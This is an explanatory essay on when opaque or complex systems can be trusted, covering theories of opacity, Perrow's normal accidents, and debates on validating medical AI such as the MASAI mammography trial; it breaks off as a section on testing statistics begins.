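# When is a complex system too opaque to trust with important decisions?

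## What makes a system complex, and what makes it opaque?

Hospitals, courts, banks, airlines and governments all rely on systems that no single person fully understands. Some are programs that a few engineers wrote decades ago and many others have patched since. Some are industrial plants with thousands of valves and sensors. A growing number are neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples and store it as millions or billions of numbers. Relying on a system means acting on its output without rechecking it, as a pilot does with a flight computer. Reliance counts as trust only when there are good reasons for it. Engineers, philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have all asked when to trust a system that can badly harm people, but they do not always mean the same thing by "complex" and "opaque".

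A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot follow how it gets from input to output, whatever the reason. Its complexity depends on its parts and how they can affect one another. Opacity and complexity often occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

### Opaque to whom, and for what reason

In a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand a system. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret. The workings may be open, but written in code that most of the people affected cannot read. Or even an expert with full access may not understand the system, because a learned model weighs a very large number of features at once, in a way that suits mathematical optimisation but does not match the reasoning a person would give. Size alone does not make a system opaque in this third way, since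 a tax code runs to thousands of pages and a lawyer can still explain any of them.

What would help depends on why the system is opaque. If a company is keeping it secret, publishing the details would solve that, though whether the company will publish is a question of power. If people lack the expertise to understand it, they can get training or hire an expert. But neither publication nor expertise helps a specialist who has read everything and still cannot tell why the model flagged one patient and not the next. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) builds a taxonomy on the principle that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity.

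Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who doesn't know why a system made its decision and whether they could find out. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank tells a customer only that the system declined the application, but the bank could find out why. It is standard, or "black box", opacity when the analysts don't know why either, and deep when they could never find out. Müller ties standard opacity to machine learning, which seems too narrow, since even experts on a hand-written program can fail to understand it.

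Much of this work goes back to a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had scientific simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to judging its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. Whether a system is opaque therefore depends on the person and the time. A flight-control program may be transparent to the team that wrote it but opaque to the pilot, and ten years later it may be opaque to the team as well.

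The word "all" makes the definition strict. A process is opaque to anyone who misses a single relevant element, so nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everybody. Opacity in this sense therefore cannot be a sufficient reason to refuse a system. Whether a process is opaque depends mostly on what counts as "relevant", which Humphreys lets vary with the kind of process. For example, a step that one mathematician needs to accept a proof may be too trivial for another to mention.

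Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

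A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Climate models lose functional transparency through "kludges", local patches that make the model work for no principled reason. After enough of them, the model may no longer run the algorithm described in its documentation. Structural transparency failed in cosmology, where scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the results of running the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. A team needs run transparency when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, because reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal the problem. An engineer can follow every number through the layers of a small neural network for one image, predict the classification, and still not know what rule the network uses to tell one kind of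 image from another.

Creel uses these distinctions to argue against Humphreys, who attributed opacity partly to speed. A fast computation leaves a record that people can study afterwards. It is opaque when the record would take longer than a lifetime to check, or when every step is clear but nobody can see how the steps combine. The criticism seems right. An investigator who holds the complete log of a failure has run transparency, but possibly no other kind.

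A method that is readable in a small system can also become opaque in a large one. Luke Muehlhauser discussed this in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Logic-based systems, whose knowledge programmers write out as explicit statements, are commonly considered more transparent than statistical ones. Muehlhauser granted that 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but asked whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A user can at least query the network for the probability of a particular statement, while the rule system may not allow such a query.

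The advantage disappears quickly as the number of rules grows. At a minute per rule, a person could read 200 rules in a little over three hours and 100,000 in about forty working weeks. But rules also affect one another, and 200 rules make 19,900 pairs, while 100,000 make about five billion. Every rule can be clear while nobody knows what the rules will do together. Better inspection tools help, and Muehlhauser wondered how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

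### Perrow's two criteria

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of accidents in complex systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies are prone to disaster because of how their parts fit together, even when the parts and staff are good. He proposed two criteria, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that the parts have so little slack between them that a fault in one spreads before anyone can step in.

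Interactions tend to be complex where one component serves several subsystems, where unrelated equipment stands close together, or where operators must infer the state of the plant from indirect readings. Coupling is tight where the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order and only one method works. Making a system more efficient often makes its interactions more complex and its coupling tighter. For example, a chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but if the heat exchanger fails, operators see the symptoms of both stages mixed together.

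Perrow's example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, which Dick Piccard prepared for a course, describes the sequence of events. On March 28, 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies water for the turbines. The leak probably caused a false signal, and two pumps stopped in the secondary cooling system, which draws heat from the reactor's coolant. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. The reactor shut itself down, but the fuel kept giving off heat. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let coolant out, then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered the command to close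 rather than the valve's actual position. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds.

The operators then followed their training. A surge tank that protected the pipes from shock seemed about to fill with water, so they cut back the emergency flow of cold water into the reactor, which was losing coolant. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the total. Over half of the core melted. According to Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. Three of the four failures had occurred before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The combination baffled the people in the control room because of the system's complexity, and its coupling left them almost no time to work out what was wrong.

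Perrow made the criteria the axes of a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. Nuclear plants are at the complex, tightly coupled extreme. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when it fails, people can see what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex because its departments affect one another in many ways, but it is loosely coupled because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Air traffic is near the middle of the chart. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its own *Normal Accidents*, judges that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

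Perrow would abandon nuclear power, restrict DNA research, and keep chemical plants while improving them, although this chart places all three among the complex, tightly coupled systems. He would also keep and improve air traffic control. According to the Ohio University review, these recommendations come from a second chart, which compares a technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. Perrow rejected nuclear power because he rated the potential harm as very large and the alternatives as cheap. Someone who disputes either estimate can accept everything he wrote about complexity and still support keeping the reactors.

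### Are accidents in such systems inevitable?

Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so equipment, procedures and operators will each fail now and then. In an interactively complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no safeguard covers. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone understands them. Adding safeguards does not refute this argument, because safeguards add parts and, according to Perrow, can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

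Better management does not easily solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires central command, because only the people at the top of the organisation see the whole system and there is no time to confer. But complexity requires leaving decisions to the operators on the spot, because only they are close enough to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this dilemma to organisations that use AI, and raises the further concern that giving AI a larger role makes the whole system harder for its operators to understand.

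The claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to deny over the very long run, but it is also rather weak. If the chance of a serious accident in one year of operation is *p*, the same every year and independent of what happened before, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This approaches 1 as *n* grows, for any *p* above zero. Over 500 reactor-years, the operating experience that existed at the time of Three Mile Island, the chance of an accident is about 39 per cent if *p* is one in a thousand, and about half of one per cent if *p* is one in 100,000. Accidents are "inevitable" in both cases, but a regulator would treat the two very differently, and we cannot determine a given plant's *p* from Perrow's criteria.

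The record is also awkward for the theory. US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these were accidents and that 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were of the interactive kind, which makes 15 to 30 a year. Most of the famous disasters were not of this kind. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill came from large and avoidable mistakes. In November 2011 Perrow (2011) gave Fukushima as an example of the disasters that normal accidents bring about. A year later, in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) denied that Fukushima was a normal accident, after the plant's owner admitted to having ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

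The 2012 essay reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents in which everyone tried very hard to be safe. Even Three Mile Island hardly fits this definition, since people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard, according to the encyclopedia entry. Such catastrophes may be very rare. The idea still supports a more modest but useful claim, that complexity and tight coupling make ordinary negligence far more dangerous than it would be elsewhere.

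A group of researchers around Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and the electricity grid. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) also lists nuclear power plants among them. These "high-reliability organisations" study every near miss and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They rehearse surprises and let anyone halt operations. They claim to combine central and local control, which Perrow thought barely possible. If these organisations belong in the dangerous corner of the chart, good practice can prevent accidents even in systems whose structure makes them likely.

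*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that most of the organizations researchers have studied as highly reliable are not complex, tightly coupled systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the tight coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited, can delay a landing or divert the plane. The systems were not complex either, since by the researchers' own account the staff knew nearly everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 components in the most critical classes and flew with more than 3,000 waivers, which are permissions to launch with a problem unresolved.

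Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's measure, which counts how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not. Almost any organisation still in business would pass that test. The number of accidents per activity over a set period is a fairer measure, and carrier landings do rather badly on it.

The reply succeeds for aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It would be circular if it treated a good safety record as evidence of loose coupling, because then no safe system could count against Perrow's theory. But anyone can inspect the sectors and separation rules without relying on accident figures. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled on any reading of Perrow, so the decoupling argument can't explain any that have run safely for decades.

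The same authors also criticize Perrow. They agree that redundancy, meaning backup parts and added protective devices, can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But they object that Perrow considered no other engineering remedy. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, loosen the coupling, or fit interlocks that block a dangerous sequence of actions. Connectors that fit only one way prevent wiring errors and add almost no complexity. Designers also do not need a complete list of causes to protect people. For example, they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship can sink.

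This reading of Perrow is a little unfair. The encyclopedia entry recommends redesigning some systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and it points out that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced. The 2012 essay argues for building in modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest and engineers can test each separately. Both sides want decoupling and simplification, but they disagree about how far a given technology can be changed in this way and what would have to be given up. Reactor fuel gives off heat for days after shutdown, however the pipes are arranged. Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and they regard how much efficiency to give up as a moral and political choice that engineers can inform but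 cannot make. If they are right, many "inevitable" accidents result from designs that people have decided to keep.

### Where AI falls on the chart

Perrow defined these accidents by failures that interact, but components that all work as intended can also combine to do harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this principle from safety engineering to AI. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates one class of cases from another. A model can score well on this measure, and the software around the model can run without a fault, yet the two together can still hurt someone.

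Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart. They rated the systems of the day as highly complex. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody could use them to predict how it would respond to a new input. Coupling was still fairly loose, because few products fed one model's output into another. The three researchers expected coupling to tighten, and warned about a proposal to put a language model in a self-driving car, where it would have to connect with the brakes and steering. Coupling has tightened since January 2023, and it is now common for a model's output to go straight to another model, or to a program that spends money or changes files.

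They add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's criteria. Models are more available than reactors, which are hard to build and stand in one place. Almost anyone can run a model, so the possible points of failure lie all over the world. Models are also incomplete, in that they work only up to some level of accuracy and may do much worse on data unlike their training data, whereas a power plant should simply work under normal conditions. Their remedy for the car is a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation before the car performs it. This is a form of decoupling, because it puts slack back into the system, provided the user reads the screen. In one of their examples of a system without that slack, a translation program turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", and police arrested an innocent man.

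The analysis is less rigorous than the chart suggests. Bianchi and colleagues treat Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's theory, though Perrow did not count it as a normal accident. A more serious problem is that most of their evidence for complexity is evidence of opacity. Perrow's criterion for complexity concerns parts that disrupt one another, which a large number of unreadable parameters does not establish. Their example of machine translation shows the difference. Older systems translated a sentence in separate stages, with checks in between that could catch an error before it spread. A modern system uses a single network, which has fewer stages to interfere with one another but is much harder to follow, so one design change can lower complexity and raise opacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, and holds that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment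 requires an account of the interactions that matter in it.

Three Mile Island shows that a complex system need not stay opaque. Engineers understood the kinds of pumps, valves and lamps the plant was built from. During the accident, however, the operators could not follow what the plant was doing, so it was opaque to them at that time in Humphreys's sense. Investigators later reconstructed the events almost second by second. They were studying an equally complex plant, but they were different observers and had more time.

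*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives an example of the reverse. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and their algebra, so they trained a neural network to predict one algebraic property of a knot from its geometric ones. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They could inspect every weight in the network, but nobody could work out a rule from the weights. Instead, they measured which geometric quantities the predictions depended on most and found three. They framed a conjecture about these and went on to prove a result by ordinary means. The work went in sequence from network to conjecture to proof, the mathematicians could take as long as they wanted between steps, and a bad hint from the network would only have wasted their time.

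## Must a system be understood before it is relied on?

The mathematicians who used a neural network to study knots could check what it suggested by proving a theorem, but a doctor or a judge usually cannot prove that a system's answer is correct. When nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, people may have only a record of how often it has been right, and they disagree about whether that is enough to justify relying on it. Most of the argument concerns medicine, where the errors and benefits of such systems can be large.

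### Aspirin, lithium and the case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine a well-tested record is enough to justify relying on a system. Doctors have relied on evidence that a drug helps without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

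London accepts that explanations carry more weight in other fields. Structural engineers know how their materials behave and what loads a bridge will bear, so their explanation of why it will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical theory is far less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail.

Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. A false theory of drug action led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Researchers cut short a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because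 those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation.

On this view, a system still needs more than a high score before people rely on it. London would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from several settings and run trials comparing patient outcomes with those under existing care. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

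The argument works best where there are many similar cases, the outcome is known fairly soon, and some patients can go without the system for comparison. Nobody can run such a trial on a reactor's safety controls, because the failures that matter are too rare to measure this way. Reactor engineers have to rely more on knowing how the system works, as London's own contrast between medicine and bridges suggests.

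Berman Chan, another philosopher, objected in 2023 that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why this patient should have it, though not how it acts on the brain. The patient's mood is unstable, and lithium helped people of similar age and sex in trials, at a known rate. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient counted. Chan would still allow such a model if the doctor can confirm its advice independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestion, or if the patient's situation is so dire that there is little to lose.

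Chan draws a real distinction between not knowing how lithium works in the body and not knowing why a model chose it. But if a trial has shown that similar patients did better when their doctors used the model, the doctor has the same kind of reason to follow the model as to prescribe lithium. The objection is strongest when a model recommends a drug that researchers have tested only for some other illness, but London would not rely on an unvalidated recommendation either. Chan also argues that an explanation helps patients accept an upsetting diagnosis and persist with a hard treatment, and even a high success rate may not do that as well.

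### The patients with asthma

A well-known case makes London's position harder to apply. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home could have turned away some of the patients who most needed care. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because it let them correct the weight given to asthma.

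London replies that the network was not biased if the question was who would die *given standard treatment*, because asthma patients did die less often under that treatment. The data could not show how likely any patient was to die without it, since every record reflected whatever care the person had received. Correcting the weight for asthma would fix only the one error that somebody had noticed. London would instead work out which questions a data set can answer and use the model only for those.

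London seems right that the mistake lay in the proposed use, but the usual testing would not have exposed it. Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of its training, and the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so the network would have passed. A trial in which the scores decided admissions could have revealed the problem, but only after patients had come to harm. Someone who could read the model and knew how hospitals treat asthma could have found the problem without putting patients at risk. The case shows that a model has to be validated for the particular decision it will be used to make, though one case does not establish how often inspection finds problems that tests miss.

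### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán has developed a general theory of when a good record justifies belief, called *computational reliabilism*. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) contrasts it with the transparency view. Under the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Under computational reliabilism, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various "reliability indicators".

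One argument for this view is that transparency may only move the problem. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine an opaque algorithm that classifies skin cancers and a second algorithm that explains how it does so. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the explanation, and the second algorithm may be as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact. It doesn't apply to an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow without a second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators.

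Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- Technical performance includes error rates, validation against real data, and the past successes and failures of similar methods. Durán counts poor testing and cryptic error messages against the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm builds on accepted concepts and theories, and whether people with the right expertise chose its data and settings.
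- The social construction of reliability is the debate, replication and further testing through which a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm and its outputs.

BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, had indicators of all three types. It proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The system performed well and drew on established knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs, but this did not settle who should take baricitinib. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be most dangerous for patients whose immune systems were already weak. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and research on the drug continued with that limit in mind.

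The theory's standard of "most of the time" is low for a program that sets chemotherapy doses, and it does not distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones. The definition also makes a person's justification depend on whether the algorithm is in fact reliable. A hospital deciding whether to buy the algorithm cannot know this directly, so it has to go by the indicators, and Durán admits to having no settled way of weighing them when they conflict. The indicators may also change from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States according to Durán, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors.

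### The network that sorted faces

Durán's main example is a system that scored very well but nobody should have believed. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network classified each face as criminal or non-criminal from features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán reads as about 95 per cent accuracy. Strictly, it means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network would score the "criminal" one higher about 95 per cent of the time.

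Wu and Zhang checked this result with some care. They retrained the network on randomly assigned labels to see whether it could score highly when there was no pattern to find, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They changed the network's architecture, and the high score remained. They also considered lighting, camera angle and clothing.

Durán argues that none of this justified believing that a particular person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and how people interpret them, and the network had no connection to research on crime or its causes. Testing it against its own labels could show that it reproduced them, but not that the labels matched anything a face could reveal about a person. Accuracy also doesn't prove that a model is right, since people can raise it by choosing data and settings that suit the model, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of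 the planets well even though it put the Earth at the centre.

Another objection is that, in practice, most of the people the network flagged could be innocent. About 40 per cent of the photographs came from the criminal group, but suppose that police used the network on 10,000 people of whom only 100 were criminals. If it correctly classified 95 per cent of each group, it would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so about 84 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

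Durán thinks transparency would not have helped. Knowing that the network relied on the curve of the mouth explains how it sorted the photographs, but gives no reason to connect mouths with crime. That is correct, but transparency can still undermine a belief it can't justify. Anyone who learned that the mouth mattered would want to know whether people had posed differently for the two sets of pictures. Durán partly concedes this in a note, saying that an explanation might reveal that the network ignored everything of scientific interest.

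London's rule leads to the same conclusion as Durán's theory, because Wu and Zhang had validated their model only for sorting photographs like theirs. As with the asthma patients, the model was accurate about something other than what its users wanted to know.

### Does trust require reasons?

*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) argues that a system might be accurate about the right question and still not deserve trust. Relying on someone, such as a barista, requires only good reason to think them competent. Trusting them also requires good reason to think they will act on one's behalf. Suppose a broker knows that a client cares deeply about climate change but invests the client's money in coal. The client may feel betrayed even if the returns are excellent. Judging whether someone deserves this kind of trust requires knowing how and why they act, which an opaque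 system does not reveal.

Von Eschenbach applies this to Deep Patient, a network that learned from twelve years of medical records covering 700,000 people. It predicted future illness better than simpler algorithms or people. But researchers did not know how it reached its predictions, so they could not learn from it or tell patients which factors put them at risk.

Trust in someone's motives is a stronger notion than trust as justified reliance, and it fits people better than programs. A client can ask about a broker's motives. With a program, the nearest question is whether the goals and value judgements its makers built in suit the people it affects. The makers may be able to answer that without tracing every calculation.

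Von Eschenbach proposes looking for trust in the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines. The patient trusts the doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands some explanation of the system. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a similar chain in research, where scientists depend on work they cannot check and so need to trust colleagues who can answer for it. A program cannot be held to account in that way. If nobody at the end of the chain understands the system, the technician can offer the doctor little more than its test results, so trust then rests on the kind of evidence London and Durán recommend.

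### The charge of a double standard

Human judgement is opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons, but people are often mistaken about why they made a decision and invent a reason afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who says that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decision-maker likes the applicant.

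Zerilli and colleagues think people should have some right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a machine's inner workings when a person would have to give only practical reasons, usually the deciding factor and a brief defence of it. The Psychologist reported one research team's warning that holding accurate algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate people may harm social welfare. It added that much depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate.

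One reply is that machine opacity is more dangerous than human opacity. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, demanding more transparency of AI is a mistake. Hill rejects the second premise because the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so their results are fairly predictable, while AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals. For example, people will go on being racist in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate in a way nobody thinks to look for.

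Hill also calls human opacity "safe", which overstates the case. The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence. Hospitals have long experience with human doctors, so they have some idea of how the next one will go wrong, but experience with one model may not help much in predicting the mistakes of a different model, or even of the next version of the same one.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on the ground that people design algorithms and can change them. Their example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stabilising software, which pushed the nose down. Explaining this the way people explain their own actions, by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, would not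 help anyone prevent another crash. Engineers needed to know that the design depended on a single sensor. Boeing could have used a second one, whereas nobody can rewire a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this greater control brings greater responsibility.

This argument is persuasive for flight software, where an engineer who finds the flaw can usually see what to change. It is less persuasive for a neural network, because an engineer with access to every weight may still not know which ones to change. It also doesn't follow that people should escape scrutiny. London notes that a computer system's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's, and wants studies to test both on the same task.

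### When a less accurate tool might help more

A medical tool's effect on patients depends on how doctors interpret and act on its output, as well as on its accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that a less accurate model that doctors can interpret may therefore produce better results than a more accurate one that they cannot. Studies of "algorithmic aversion" have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts or the algorithm seems opaque to them.

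A readable tool could lead to better decisions than a more accurate opaque one if doctors follow it more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors on their own are right in 80 per cent of cases. An opaque tool is right in 95 per cent, but doctors follow it only 60 per cent of the time, regardless of whether it is right. Together they are right in 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 per cent of cases. A readable tool is right in only 92 per cent, but doctors follow it 90 per cent of the time, so together they are right in 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8 per cent. The difference would be larger if reading the tool also helped doctors to spot its mistakes.

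With other numbers the opaque tool does better, and Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that readable tools are always superior. They also mention evidence that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, in which case choosing an interpretable model may not reduce accuracy. Their main conclusion is that preferring accuracy without regard to outcomes can also be a lethal prejudice. London would have trouble disagreeing, since he objected only to a *blanket* preference for simpler models and asked for trials that measure outcomes. Both sides therefore need evidence about what happens to patients when doctors use a particular tool. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues wrote that such evidence was lacking even for the most accurate systems.

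### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, has since provided some evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored the images first. Low-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

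The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
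| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher, and they could. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI lowered the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) calls this a 12 per cent reduction, which is more than the interval supports. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, so at the least they did as well with much less work.

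The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but its value to patients is less certain. According to ecancer's counts, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra cancers found by screening in the AI group would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may be dangerous cancers that doctors can now treat early, and others might never have caused any harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which.

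The trial supports London on the central point. Researchers did not need to explain how the network scored an image to find out whether women did at least as well when radiologists used it. The trial does not test Hatherley and colleagues' argument, because it did not compare the opaque system with a readable one.

At least one radiologist also read every scan, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI, and its results do not justify leaving the diagnosis to the AI. The system's score determined only how many radiologists read each scan and where the system directed their attention. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of this kind. A team achieves complementarity if it makes fewer or less serious errors than either member would alone, or *L*<sub>team</sub> < min(*L*<sub>human</sub>,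 *L*<sub>AI</sub>), where *L* is a measure of error. MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it could not show whether the radiologists corrected the system's mistakes or overruled it when it was right. Even a team with an excellent record gives a radiologist no direct way to tell whether the AI is right about the scan on the screen.

The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with a different system or less experienced radiologists could not assume it would get the same results.

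## How much testing does it take to show that a system is safe enough?

The MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women to compare two cancer rates that were both between one and two per thousand. Many systems have to fail far less often than that, and rarer failures take more tests to rule out. The number of tests needed is easiest to calculate when testers treat the system as a closed box, meaning they give it inputs, check the outputs and count the failures without looking inside.

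### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

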